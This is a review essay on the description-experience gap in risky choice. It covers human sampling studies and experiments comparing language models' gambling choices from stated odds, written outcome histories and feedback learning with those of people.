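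With copied odds, the gap was 4.8 points in the study by Rakow and colleagues and 10 in Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig (2010). Copying the odds, known as yoking, removes sampling error completely, but it can also hide a real difference. If a sampler saw only zeros from the 32-point option, the yoked description offers a choice between nothing for certain and 3 points for certain, and everyone takes the 3 points in either format. Such pairs pull the average gap towards zero but provide no evidence about how people weigh rare outcomes.

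Wulff and colleagues tried to avoid these complications by searching their pool for choices in which the observed frequency fell within 10% of the true probability. They found 3,681, about 9% of the total. The gap remained in these choices, and it appeared in five of the six problems with enough data to examine separately. A gap can therefore arise without sampling error, although sampling error is its largest known cause.

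### Recent draws and unknown payoffs

Recency, the extra influence of late outcomes, is one possible cause of the remaining gap. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so recency would reduce its influence even in a representative sample. When Hertwig and colleagues split each person's draws into halves, the first half predicted 59% of final choices and the second half 75%.

Later results were mixed. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found that later draws counted for more, nine found no difference, and two found that earlier draws counted for more. The effect depended on whether people could decide for themselves when to stop. A person who stops as soon as one option looks clearly better will often have just seen the draw that settled the matter. Later draws will then predict the choice better than earlier ones, even if the person gives all of them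 equal weight. (Feedback learning produces a more complicated pattern, the wavy recency effect.)

People in the usual sampling experiment also don't know which payoffs are possible. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* points out that most of the evidence came from minor variations of this one design, which changed both the format and the information people had. Klingebiel and Zhu note that studies in which the experimenter listed the possible payoffs found little underweighting and sometimes found overweighting.

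Not knowing the payoffs can even make overweighting look like underweighting. Suppose one button gives 4 points with probability 0.80 and otherwise 0, while a second always gives 3. A person who has seen the first button give sometimes 4 and sometimes 0 may suspect that the second also gives 0 occasionally, even though it has given 3 every time so far. If this suspicion leads them to choose the first button, an analyst will conclude that they gave too little weight to its 20% chance of nothing, when they actually gave too much weight to the impossible outcome of getting 0 from the second.

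### Reading a record of someone else's draws

Most of these experiments compare samples with stated probabilities. Klingebiel and Zhu added a written record of another person's draws, which is the closest human counterpart to an outcome history. They wanted to separate the effect of drawing a sample from the effect of having only a sample as evidence.

The two experiments, with 214 students and 299 online workers, had three groups. The first group drew its own samples, and the draws stayed on the screen. The second saw the finished records of those draws and was told they came from earlier plays of the same machines. The third read probabilities equal to the frequencies in those records. Everyone knew which payoffs were possible. This design ruled out sampling error, forgotten draws and unknown payoffs as explanations for any difference between the groups.

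A gap remained between people who drew samples themselves and people who read probabilities, with people who read records in between. The odds of choosing as if underweighting a rare outcome were 1.58 times as high for people who drew samples as for people who read probabilities, and 1.36 times as high as for people who read records (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.95). About two thirds of the estimated gap lay between drawing samples and reading records, but chance could account for that part.

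People who had samples, whether drawn or written, also adjusted their choices to how strongly the sample supported one option. They did this more readily than people who read equivalent probabilities, and they earned more on average as a result. This makes it hard to argue that people simply handle samples badly. These findings apply to samples of at least five draws that included both possible outcomes, because Klingebiel and Zhu left the others out of their main analysis.

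If the uncertainty of a sample causes part of the gap, longer samples should reduce it. Hau, Pleskac and Hertwig found a smaller gap with 50 draws than with 5, and a study that used 300 draws found no significant difference from stated probabilities. But the experiments with 100 draws in the table above still found gaps of around 15 to 20 points, so longer samples don't always eliminate the gap.

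### Separating ambiguity, memory and sampling bias

Cubitt and colleagues tried to separate the possible causes in one experiment. They randomly assigned 198 people to one of five versions of a card task. Each gamble was a deck of cards in two colours, and the colour of a randomly drawn card decided the payoff. The gambles with rare outcomes paid either £16 or nothing.

People in the description version read the percentage of each colour. In the other four versions they turned over cards one at a time:

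- In the fullest version, they saw all 40 cards once and knew that this was the whole deck. A table of every card they had turned over stayed on the screen while they chose. They therefore had exactly the same information as people who read the percentages.
- To test memory, Cubitt and colleagues removed the table.
- To test ambiguity, which means not knowing the exact odds, they kept the table but didn't tell people that the 40 cards were the whole deck.
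- To test sampling bias, they left people uncertain in the same way but let them see only 18 cards, too few to reproduce the true proportions.

Participants then chose five times between each gamble and a sure amount, which went up or down depending on the previous answer. These choices gave an estimate of the gamble's certainty equivalent.

Looking only at the first choice for each gamble, Cubitt and colleagues found an average gap of 9.35 points between the description version and the four others, very close to the 9.7 points in the meta-analysis. Of the possible causes, only a sample in which the rare colour came up too infrequently had a statistically significant effect by itself. Changing the presentation, removing the table and leaving the odds uncertain each shifted choices in the expected direction, but by amounts small enough to be chance. With only about 40 people in each version,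 the experiment could easily have missed modest effects.

The published results of this experiment include a comparison that isolates the effect of knowing that one has seen the whole deck. It shows no significant effect on choice rates, or on the fitted weights at any of the nine probabilities tested. Klingebiel and Zhu nevertheless cite the experiment as a sign that people choose differently when they have this knowledge.

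The evidence for memory is slightly better. When Cubitt and colleagues fitted a weighting function to all five choices, people without the table gave significantly less weight to a 2.5% chance of winning than people who had read the percentages. The differences at 5% and 10% fell just short of significance. But the two groups differed in both how the information was presented and how much they had to remember. Removing the table alone had a significant effect at only one of the nine probabilities. If the nine tests were independent, there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant result even if removing the table had no real effect.

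The version with the table and an uncertain deck most resembles an outcome history. People could see every past result but didn't know whether the proportions matched the true odds. Their choices didn't differ significantly from those of people who read the percentages. On this evidence, most people who read a complete and representative record should choose much as they would from stated odds.

### Underweighting in choices, overweighting in the fitted model

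Cubitt and colleagues' fitted curves show that people gave small probabilities too much weight in every version without sampling bias, even when they had learned those probabilities by turning over cards. This is puzzling because the literature on decisions from experience began with the finding that people choose as if they give rare outcomes too little weight.

Both claims can be true of the same person because they are based on different probabilities. *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices Between a Described and an Experienced Option?* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) draws this distinction clearly. Researchers who count choices compare them with the true odds, which the chooser never saw, while those who fit a weighting function usually start from the frequencies in the person's own sample.

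A person with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters who is told the odds will always choose a 10% chance of 32 points over 3 points for sure. The weighting function turns the 10% into about 19%, which gives the gamble a value of 3.9, compared with 2.6 for the sure amount. If the person draws seven times from the risky option instead of being told the odds, the choice depends on the sample. In 52% of samples, the 32 appears at least once, for an observed frequency of at least 14%. The person overweights that frequency too, and gambles. In the other 48%, the 32 never appears, so the person takes the 3 points.

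Over many samples, this person takes the gamble 52% of the time from experience and 100% of the time from stated odds. The person applies the same weighting function in both formats, so a model fitted to the observed frequencies will recover the same overweighting in both. The rates differ because the rare outcome never appears in some samples, and the function gives no weight to an outcome with an observed frequency of zero. Comparing only the rates would wrongly suggest that the person gives the rare outcome less weight in experience.

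This explains how the two findings can coexist, but not the shape of the weighting function for experience, on which the studies disagree. Cubitt and colleagues found overweighting in both formats, though less in experience. Tiede and colleagues cite two 2016 studies, by Kellen, Pachur and Hertwig and by Glöckner and colleagues, that found more overweighting in experience. Klingebiel and Zhu also used the observed frequencies, but their estimates show underweighting for people who drew their own samples.

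Differences in the problems may be partly responsible. The two studies from 2016 supplied most of the meta-analysis's choices between two risky options, whereas all of Cubitt and colleagues' problems and all of Klingebiel and Zhu's included a sure amount. Noise may also contribute. Tiede and colleagues mention that people's impressions of sampled probabilities may be less certain and therefore drift towards the middle of the scale. This drift raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, which appears in a fitted model as stronger overweighting of rare outcomes.

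### Choosing between a described and an experienced option

In nearly all of this research, people either read about both options or sample both. In everyday life, people often choose between an option they have experienced and one they know only from a description. Tiede and colleagues give the example of a patient who compares a familiar medicine with a new one they have only read about in a leaflet.

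In two experiments, they compared these mixed choices with choices in which both options had the same format. They fitted prospect theory to the payoffs and frequencies that people had actually seen, to account for sampling error. As in earlier work, the fitted functions differed clearly between people who read about both options and people who sampled both. If each format had its own effect on how people value an option, the mixed choices should have shown the same difference between the option people read about and the one they sampled.

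In mixed choices, the value and weighting functions for the two options were indistinguishable, and people showed no general preference for either format. Tiede and colleagues suggest that people convert both options into a common form to compare them. For example, someone who reads "10%" for one option may start to think of the other as a percentage too.

On this account, how a person values a sampled gamble depends partly on how they learned about the alternative. People also tended to draw more samples from an option when the other option was described than when they had to sample both.

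## An experiment giving language models stated odds or written histories

Ge and colleagues gave language models the same gambles as stated odds and as written outcome histories. Most of the commercial reasoning models chose only slightly differently between the two formats. Conversational models and most of the reasoning models that anyone can download chose very differently when they read histories. One might expect the format to make little difference, because a model reading a history has the whole record in view, and most people who can see a complete and representative record seem to choose much as they would from stated odds.

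### The questions

The experiment uses three pairs of gambles: a 0.33 chance of winning $100 against a 0.34 chance of $96, a 0.80 chance of $5,000 against a sure $3,500, and a 0.10 chance of $7 against a 0.20 chance of $4. Each pair also has a loss version, in which the chooser loses these amounts instead.

Ge and colleagues kept the pairs close to well-known ones from behavioural economics but changed the numbers so that a model would be less likely to recognise them. One of the changes is slight, since the payoffs in the $100 and $96 pair are 1/25 of those in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 choice between 2,500 with probability 0.33 and 2,400 with probability 0.34.

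Each model answered these six questions with the odds stated. It also answered 48 questions with histories, because each of the six came with eight pairs of lists, four with 20 payoffs per option and four with 100. (Slides for a talk by Ge and colleagues give 50 as the longer length, but the paper uses 100 throughout.) All 54 questions appeared in both orders and with three instructions for the answer: the letter alone, the letter with a one-sentence explanation, or the letter with a brief mathematical explanation. That makes 54 × 2 × 3 = 324 questions per model, each asked 10 times, for a total of 3,240 answers.

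Only 36 of the 324 questions state the odds. The other 288, or 89%, show histories, so a result that pools all the questions mainly reflects the history questions.

### The models and the people

The 20 models are less varied than one might expect from a group that size. Seven are commercial models that Ge and colleagues treated as black boxes. Three are reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro), and four are conversational (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5). Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude-Haiku-4.5 can also run with step-by-step reasoning switched on, so whether they belong in the conversational group may depend on the settings.

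Another seven, from the Qwen and Olmo families, are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Four of the seven are reasoning models. (DeepSeek publishes its weights too, but Ge and colleagues grouped its models with the black boxes.) The remaining six are versions of the Olmo models saved earlier in training.

For comparison, Ge and colleagues recruited 360 people in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person answered six questions. Pay averaged $24 an hour. The instructions asked people to choose the option they preferred and did not mention any payment that depended on the outcomes.

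The group therefore gave 2,160 answers. If these were spread evenly over the 54 questions in both orders, each question would have 20 answers in each order. A choice rate near 50% based on 20 answers has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so some of the variation in the human data must be chance. If people's underlying choice rates varied between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, even a perfect model of those rates would reach a correlation of only about 0.8 with the observed rates.

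### What the correlations measure

Ge and colleagues compared choosers in pairs by correlating their choice rates across all the questions. A correlation of 1 means the two rates rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. They treated the expected-value maximiser as a chooser whose rate is always 0 or 1.

This measure reflects the pattern of choices but not how strong the preferences are. Suppose one model picks the option with the higher expected value 60% of the time on every question. Its correlation with the expected-value maximiser is 1, even though it picks the worse option 40% of the time. Another model always picks the better option on 90% of the questions and always picks the worse one on the rest. Its correlation is only 0.8, although it makes far fewer bad choices. Ge and colleagues also calculated the mean squared difference between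 choice rates, which is larger for the first model (0.16 against 0.10). They report that the two measures typically led to the same conclusions.

For a model that never changes its answer when the question is repeated, and whose errors fall equally on both options, the correlation has a simple form:

correlation = 2a − 1,

where a is the share of questions on which the model picks the option with the higher expected value. A correlation of 0.86 then corresponds to 93% of the questions, and 0.50 corresponds to 75%.

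The size of an error doesn't affect the correlation either. With stated odds, a model that always gets the $100 and $96 pair wrong and the other two pairs right has a correlation of 0.33. A model that gets only the pair with the sure $3,500 wrong has the same correlation, even though its mistake costs $500 on average and the first model's costs 36 cents.

### Two groups of models

The commercial models fell into two groups that match their training, reasoning models and conversational models. Correlations between models in the same group were above 0.8 and mostly around 0.9 or higher. Correlations across the groups were typically 0.6 or lower.

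The reasoning models were close to the expected-value maximiser, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. All the conversational models had correlations below 0.5. Since most of the questions use histories, these correlations show that the three commercial reasoning models can read a long list of payoffs and usually act on it as a risk-neutral agent would.

None of the models chose much like people. Claude-Haiku-4.5 came closest among the commercial models, with a correlation of 0.42, and the reasoning models chose less like people than the conversational ones did. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of the expected-value maximiser.

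Ge and colleagues attribute this low figure largely to their gambles, which they selected to bring out human departures from expected value. Prospect theory supports this explanation. A perfectly consistent chooser with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters agrees with the expected-value maximiser on the $100 and $96 pair but disagrees on the other two, for both gains and losses. Their choices would have a correlation of −0.33 with stated odds. The same reasoning models could closely match people on gambles where people usually pick the option with the higher expected value.

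The correlation of 0.14 between people and the expected-value maximiser also limits how closely a model can match both. Any model that exactly matches the maximiser must have a correlation of 0.14 with people on the same questions, and a model with a correlation of 0.86 with the maximiser can reach at most about 0.63 with people. The reasoning models' low similarity to people therefore partly follows from their high similarity to the maximiser.

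Shared agreement with expected value can't explain Claude-Haiku-4.5's resemblance to people. If the model and people departed from expected value in unrelated ways, their correlation would be the product of their correlations with the expected-value maximiser, which is less than 0.07. A correlation of about 0.4 remains after removing what both share with the maximiser, so the model and the human group tended to depart from expected value on the same questions.

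The division into two groups doesn't depend on the prompt's exact opening words. In the published version of the paper, Ge and colleagues tried three openings ("You will be provided with", "Here are" and "Please consider") on four reasoning and four conversational models. The correlations among reasoning models averaged 0.91 and never fell below 0.82. The correlations between reasoning and conversational models averaged 0.31, although one pair reached 0.78.

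### Sensitivity to order and to gains or losses

To measure the effect of order, Ge and colleagues compared how often a model chose the same gamble when it came first and when it came second. The score is 1 minus the average difference between these rates, so a model unaffected by order scores 1. They also checked whether the model's choice reversed when gains became losses. A model that chooses the $5,000 gamble 80% of the time as a gain should choose it 20% of the time as a loss, and the score falls as the rates move away from this pattern.

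Order and the switch between gains and losses both strongly affected the conversational models. Order had almost no effect on the reasoning models, and the switch affected them only slightly. People resembled the reasoning models on both measures, and Ge and colleagues were surprised that the switch affected people less than it affected the conversational models.

The way the scores work makes this less surprising. The gain-loss score doesn't measure loss aversion or the usual human change in risk attitude between gains and losses. Someone who takes a sure gain of $3,500 but gambles to avoid a sure loss of $3,500 gets a perfect score for reversing their choice. Someone who is equally cautious about gains and losses takes the sure amount both times and scores zero on that pair. The median person of prospect theory would score 1 on all three pairs.

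Indecision also raises both consistency scores. A chooser who tosses a coin on every question gets a perfect score for order and for gains and losses, because the choice rate is always 50%. If D is the decisiveness score, which runs from 0.5 to 1, each consistency score is at least 2 − 2D. This minimum is 0.8 when D is 0.6 and 0.1 when D is 0.95. The human group was much less decisive than any of the commercial models, partly because different people prefer different options. Its high consistency therefore doesn't show that individuals ignored order or whether outcomes were gains or losses.

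The change between formats fits this explanation. The human group became more decisive and less consistent with histories, with changes of at least 6%. Ge and colleagues saw no such pattern in any model.

### How much the format changed the models' choices

All the commercial models behaved less like the expected-value maximiser and more like the human group when they read histories instead of odds. The shift away from the maximiser was small in GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 and more noticeable in Gemini-2.5-Pro.

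The conversational models differed widely in how closely they followed expected value when the odds were stated. When given written histories instead, they all followed it much less closely and behaved much more alike, with correlations above 0.68 between conversational models of all sizes, including the open-weight ones.

Short histories tend to exaggerate the difference between options, so a model that could calculate the averages would often have had a clearer choice than with the stated odds. But the conversational models did worse with the histories, which suggests that they had trouble extracting the averages or didn't use them.

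Random answering can't explain the change either, because the conversational models departed from expected value in similar ways. A shared preference for the option in a particular position could cause this similarity. If several models favour whichever option comes first, their choice rates for a given gamble will rise and fall together as Ge and colleagues swap the order, even if the payoffs have no influence. Averaging each model's choice rates across the two orders before calculating the correlations would remove this effect and show how much the models still agreed about the gambles.

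The abstract's claim that reasoning models behave similarly in both formats describes the commercial models much better than the open-weight ones. With stated odds, the open-weight reasoning models behaved almost identically to one another, with correlations of at least 0.98, and followed expected value closely. With histories, nearly all of them departed far from expected value.

Even so, among the open-weight models, the reasoning models stayed closer to expected value than the conversational ones. Larger size seems to have helped, since models with 30 or 32 billion parameters departed from expected value less than those with 7 billion. The changes may also differ in kind. When the models read histories, a fitted prospect-theory model still predicted the choices of three of the four finished reasoning models well, but it predicted those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B poorly.

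A test with stated odds alone would have ranked the open-weight reasoning models alongside GPT-5.1. Their problem appears only when they have to work out the odds from a record of past outcomes. In their slides, Ge and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with explicit probabilities may overstate how rational a model is.

### Why histories made models look more human

The human group's choices were closer to expected value with histories than with stated odds, which Ge and colleagues describe as somewhat surprising. The models' choices moved in the opposite direction.

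Earlier human experiments predict this result for two of the three pairs, because people who sample outcomes usually choose as if they gave rare ones less weight than people who read the odds do. Giving rare outcomes less weight favours the $5,000 gamble over the sure $3,500, and the $4 option over the 10% chance of $7. Both favoured options have the higher expected value. In Hertwig and colleagues' choice between 3 points for sure and a 10% chance of 32, the same tendency led people away from the 10% chance, which had the higher expected value. The human result may therefore depend on these particular gambles, and it doesn't show that histories make people more rational in general.

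A model's correlation with people can rise because people's choices move closer to the model's, even if the model's choices don't change. If a model always picks the higher expected value in both formats, and people's correlation with that strategy rises from 0 with stated odds to 0.4 with histories (invented figures), the model's correlation with people rises by the same amount. Ge and colleagues give this as the likely reason why the reasoning models' correlations with people increased.

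The same mechanism can affect a conversational model that moves away from expected value. Suppose the model's correlation with the maximiser falls from 0.7 to 0.4 while people's correlation with the maximiser rises from 0 to 0.4. If the model and people depart from expected value in unrelated ways, the correlation between them still rises, from 0.7 × 0 = 0 to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This increase would not be evidence of a human-like attitude to risk. A larger increase would require some shared pattern in the departures. Claude-Haiku-4.5's pooled result suggests such a pattern, but it could still come from the order of the options.

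To test whether histories make a model choose more like people, an analyst could compare the model with the same human data in both formats, or remove the part of the correlation explained by expected value. It would also help to check, for each pair of gambles, whether histories raise or lower the share choosing a given gamble in people and in the model. The model's choices can become more similar to people's overall even when histories shift the two in opposite directions, which is roughly what happened here.

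### Which expected value the histories count against

Ge and colleagues don't specify whether their expected-value maximiser uses the true odds or the averages in the lists, and the paper doesn't link to code that would settle the question.

The results suggest that Ge and colleagues measured the correlations against the averages in the lists rather than the true odds. A reader who always picked the higher average would agree with the true odds on only about two thirds of these histories, for a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.45. Yet the commercial reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 over all the questions, most of which were histories. Such a reader could reach a correlation of 1 with the true odds only if none of the lists reversed the true order. If Ge and colleagues drew the lists independently and used the same ones for gains and losses, the chance of this is about 1 in 10,000.

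If the maximiser's choice was based on the averages of the listed outcomes, sampling error can't explain the conversational models' poor results with histories, because that choice would change with the lists. The human result would also match the data that Wulff and colleagues pooled, in which people who sampled outcomes did better by the same standard than people who read the odds. If the choice was based on the true odds, misleading lists would explain part of every model's decline, and the near-perfect scores would be hard to understand.

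### How far the results extend

With only three pairs, a few gambles can determine the whole result. The stated-odds questions contain six different choices, and the other 30 questions repeat them with a new order or answer instruction. There are more histories, but each pair has only four lists of each length. If four 20-payoff lists for the $7 option are drawn independently, there is about a 40% chance that at least one contains no $7. That question would then be a choice between an option that appears to pay nothing and one that sometimes pays $4.

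The pooled correlations also hide differences between the pairs. In human experiments, the gap is usually large when one option is a sure amount and small or absent when both are risky. Ge and colleagues used one pair of the first kind and two of the second, so separate results for each pair could show whether the models follow the same pattern. They acknowledge that their factors may interact and that pooling can mislead, even reversing a trend that holds within each subgroup. They expect that studying these interactions reliably would require many more gambles.

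None of the choices involves both gains and losses, so the experiment can't show whether models are loss-averse. The differences between the gain and loss versions could have other causes, such as a model overlooking the word "lose" or the minus signs in a list.

The answers also don't show whether a model preferred certainty or misread the history, because no prompt asked it to report how often each payoff appeared.

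The limit of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) on each output may also have affected the results. Ge and colleagues excluded answers without a valid choice from the choice rates. If the limit covered a reasoning model's working as well as its answer, it would most often have cut off long calculations on the 100-payoff lists. The remaining answers would then come disproportionately from runs in which the model found a short way to decide.

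The human comparison also has weaknesses. People apparently had no money at stake in their choices, though Wulff and colleagues found no clear difference in the description-experience gap when studies paid people based on their choices. Inattention is a bigger concern. Ge and colleagues repeated the analysis without participants who had spent less than 8 seconds per question on average, and the results hardly changed. But 8 seconds is too short to study two lists of 100 payoffs, so someone who only glanced at the longer histories could still have been included. The results therefore don't show that a "human-like" model chooses like a person who has carefully studied the record.

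People and models also had somewhat different tasks, because the human participants did not receive all three answer instructions. Both groups read computer-generated histories instead of drawing the samples themselves or experiencing the results of earlier choices. This is a realistic test for a model that reads a table of past returns before making a decision, but it can't be used to predict how an agent would behave when its own choices determine which payoffs it sees.

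There seems to be no published replication with newer models. The commercial reasoning models had strong results, so their successors plausibly handle short lists well too, but the open-weight results show that reasoning training alone doesn't ensure this. A useful replication would use more gambles, include some that mix gains and losses, ask the models for the observed frequencies, and report results under both scoring standards.

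## Experiments in which language models learn from feedback

When a model learns from feedback, its own decisions become part of the record, unlike in a written history. Horowitz and Plonsky compared language models with people in four such tasks. On average, the models seemed to underweight rare outcomes, much as people do, but from one round to the next they mostly followed a far simpler rule than people did.

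### Four tasks of 100 choices

In each task, the player chose between options A and B 100 times without being told what either could pay. After every choice, the player saw the payoffs of both options.

Two of the tasks offered a sure payoff of 0 or a gamble with a rare outcome:

- In the rare-loss task, the gamble paid 1 point with probability 0.9 and otherwise lost 10. Its expected value was −0.1.
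- In the rare-gain task, the gamble lost 1 point with probability 0.9 and otherwise paid 10. Its expected value was 0.1.

The other two tasks had no rare outcomes, and each option paid half the time. In the same-rounds task, A paid 6 and B paid 8, always in the same rounds. In the opposite-rounds task, A paid 6 and B paid 9, and exactly one of them paid in each round.

The models were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. For each task, 40 agents per model played with earlier rounds left in the chat history, and another 40 per model played with the full list of past rounds restated in every prompt. All agents had to answer with a single letter. Each of the 110 human participants played one task, and earning more points gave them a better chance of a £0.50 bonus.

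Horowitz and Plonsky compared the players with three simple rules:

- **Follow the last outcome:** take the option that paid more in the previous round.
- **Win-stay, lose-shift:** repeat a choice after a positive payoff and otherwise switch, whatever the other option paid.
- **Best average so far:** take the option with the higher average payoff up to now.

The table gives the percentage of rounds in which each player chose the gamble or option B. The percentages for the rules follow from the payoffs, with ties decided by a coin toss.

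| Player | Gamble, rare loss | Gamble, rare gain | B, same rounds | B, opposite rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71 | 28 | 91 | 65 |
| Gemini, restated history | 74 | 16 | 96 | 61 |
| Gemini, chat | 85 | 14 | 67 | 50 |
| GPT, restated history | 90 | 33 | 77 | 53 |
| GPT, chat | 82 | 49 | 59 | 51 |
| Follow the last outcome | 90 | 10 | 75 | 50 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 91 | 53 | 50 | 50 |
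| Best average so far | 46 | 54 | 99 | 88 |

People and models usually took the rare-loss gamble, which loses points on average. Apart from GPT-4o mini in the chat version, they clearly avoided the rare-gain gamble, which wins points on average. Both choices look like underweighting of the rare outcome.

Sampling error can't explain how often the people and the models took the rare-loss gamble. The expected values are so close that the gamble still has a positive average after 100 rounds in 45% of cases, but a player who chose by the averages would take it in only 46% of rounds, far less often than they did.

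### How the last-outcome rule hides a rare loss

Suppose a player who follows the last outcome starts the rare-loss task with the gamble, and the next ten rounds go like this:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble pays | 1 | 1 | 1 | −10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player takes | gamble | gamble | gamble | gamble | sure 0 | gamble | gamble | gamble | gamble | gamble |

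The player gambles in every round except round 5, when the gamble would have gained 1 point, and finishes the ten rounds with −2 points. The player would have done better by always gambling, which gives −1, or by always taking the sure option, which gives 0.

A loss completely determines the player's next choice and has no effect after that. But an analyst who saw only that the player gambles 90% of the time would conclude that the player hardly cares about a 10% chance of losing 10 points. The rule doesn't estimate probabilities, so it can't underweight them. In the rare-gain task, a player following the same rule gambles only after a win of 10, or about 10% of the time, which looks like neglect of a rare gain.

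The difference shows in the order of choices. A player who neglected the loss would keep gambling after it, while one who follows the last outcome would stop for a round and then resume. Horowitz and Plonsky found the second pattern. Their models rarely gambled immediately after a loss of 10, but one round later the loss had almost no effect.

### How well each rule matched the choices

Averaged over the four tasks, the players' choices agreed with the rules at these rates:

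| Player | Last outcome | Win-stay, lose-shift | Best average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 50% | 65% |
| Gemini, restated history | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Gemini, chat | 91% | 76% | 57% |
| GPT, restated history | 82% | 71% | 61% |
| GPT, chat | 78% | 88% | 51% |

Some of this agreement is due to chance. People took the rare-loss gamble 71% of the time, and someone following the last-outcome rule would take it 90% of the time. If people had ignored the last outcome, they would still have agreed with the rule in 67% of rounds (0.71 × 0.90 + 0.29 × 0.10), the same rate Horowitz and Plonsky observed in that task. GPT-4o mini with the restated history would have agreed by chance in 82% of rounds, but it agreed in 98%.

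The last-outcome rule and win-stay, lose-shift lead to the same or nearly the same choices in the rare-loss and opposite-rounds tasks, but the rare-gain task can separate them. Its sure option never pays a positive amount, so win-stay, lose-shift always switches away from it, and usually switches back after one round of the gamble. In the chat version of this task, 92% of GPT-4o mini's choices matched win-stay, lose-shift, and only 56% matched the last-outcome rule. The model mostly alternated between the options, apparently in response to its own payoffs alone, so it took the gamble 49% of the time, which could be mistaken for indifference.

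Failing to average reduced the models' scores most in the opposite-rounds task, where B was worth 1.5 points more per round on average. In the chat version, both models matched the last-outcome rule in 100% of these choices, after rounding, so they chose B only about half the time.

Gemini with the restated history showed the best evidence of learning. It took B in 96% of the same-rounds choices and improved steadily in both tasks that had no rare outcomes. The 96% alone is weak evidence of learning, since a player who followed the last outcome and kept the same option after a tie would also settle on B. Gemini also still took the rare-loss gamble 74% of the time, even though the restated list contained everything needed to work out the averages.

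### Waves and surprises in people's choices

In both tasks with a rare outcome, that outcome influenced people least three rounds after it happened. At that point they took the rare-loss gamble most often and the rare-gain gamble least often. The influence then grew again, a pattern psychologists call the wavy recency effect. In earlier research, the influence typically peaked about 12 to 15 rounds after the outcome.

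Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev attributed the effect in 2015 to people's search for patterns. Someone who has just seen a loss may think back to what followed earlier losses. By round 50 of the rare-loss task there have been about five, and the chance that none of them led straight to another loss is 59% (0.90^5). If none did, the gamble looks safe. Once the loss is further back, the recent past looks ordinary again, and the person can compare it with many more earlier rounds, some of which came just before a loss.

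People also tended to switch after a surprise, even one that favoured the option they had just chosen, an effect known as "surprise triggers change". Among those who had taken the rare-gain gamble, 67% left it after winning 10 points, compared with 48% after losing 1. In the rare-loss task, people who had taken the sure 0 moved to the gamble 58% of the time after seeing it lose 10, compared with 48% after seeing it win 1.

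Horowitz and Plonsky report that the models showed no such effect, though they don't give the rates. They suggest that language models have no expectations that an outcome could violate. This is doubtful, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, including the next payoff. It can assign a low probability to a payoff and still not switch in response to it.

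People's averages could come from relying on a few rounds from anywhere in the past. A player who recalled three past rounds at random, and took the option that had done better in them, would take the rare-loss gamble 73% of the time and the rare-gain gamble 27% of the time. People actually took them 71% and 28% of the time, which is close but doesn't prove that they recalled three rounds. Following only the last outcome means using a sample of one, which pushes the averages further in the same direction. Players with quite different memories of the past can therefore all seem to underweight rare events.

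### Earlier studies with slot machines

Researchers had already found in 2024 that models can learn from a record of payoffs without treating all of it alike. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3 choose between pairs of slot machines in imaginary casinos. They described its learning with a standard formula:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff − old estimate).

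The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest payoff. When α is 1, only the latest payoff counts. Claude's choices implied a rate of 0.87 when a payoff was better than expected and 0.10 when it was worse. If the estimate for a machine starts at $0.25 and the machine pays $0.50 and then nothing, the estimate rises to $0.47 and falls only to $0.42, although the two payoffs average $0.25. People in a matching experiment showed a weaker form of the same bias.

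The bias reversed for the machine that Claude had not chosen, so Claude learned more when that machine did badly. The bias disappeared in rounds where the prompt presented the choice as someone else's. So the same payoffs can affect a model differently depending on who appears to have made the choice.

*Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) showed that a model's choices may depend more on which option won an earlier comparison than on how much it paid. The experiment used eight slot machines in four fixed pairs, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. After 20 rounds, the models chose between new pairs, with the full record still in the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo tended to choose a machine that had been the better of its old pair over one that had been the worse of its pair but paid $3 more, such as the $18 machine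 over the $21 one.

The bias grew when each line of the record stated how much more one machine had paid than the other. In that condition, Llama-2-70B chose the $18 machine over the $33 one in most runs. When Hayes and colleagues asked the models to estimate each machine's payoff before choosing, the bias vanished in both models. The models could evidently extract the amounts from the record but didn't always use them.

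### Visible odds and odds learned by playing

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models and people on two games, one with hidden odds and one with visible odds. The models were GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and 120 people played each game.

In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws from four decks with hidden odds for 80 rounds. Two decks give large rewards, but heavy penalties outweigh them in the long run. The other two give smaller rewards and smaller penalties, and pay better overall. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did.

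The language models that Li and colleagues tested also had higher fitted "learning rates" than people. In that study's learning model, unlike in the slot-machine formula, a high rate means that past outcomes keep their influence. The language models therefore seemed to do nearly the opposite of following the last outcome. They were larger than the two that Horowitz and Plonsky tested, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 were reasoning models, but the tasks also differed.

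The two better decks had the same long-run return, but one gave penalties less often. In the last ten rounds, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini favoured the deck with rarer penalties, as a player who neglected rare losses would. The two reasoning models favoured the other deck, and people chose the two about equally often.

In the Cambridge Gambling Task, players can see the odds. They see ten boxes, each red or blue, guess the colour of the box that hides a coin, and bet between 5% and 95% of their current score. All five models almost always chose the more common colour. People did so less reliably, but they bet more when the odds were better. The reasoning models bet about 90% whatever the odds, while Gemini typically bet less than 30%.

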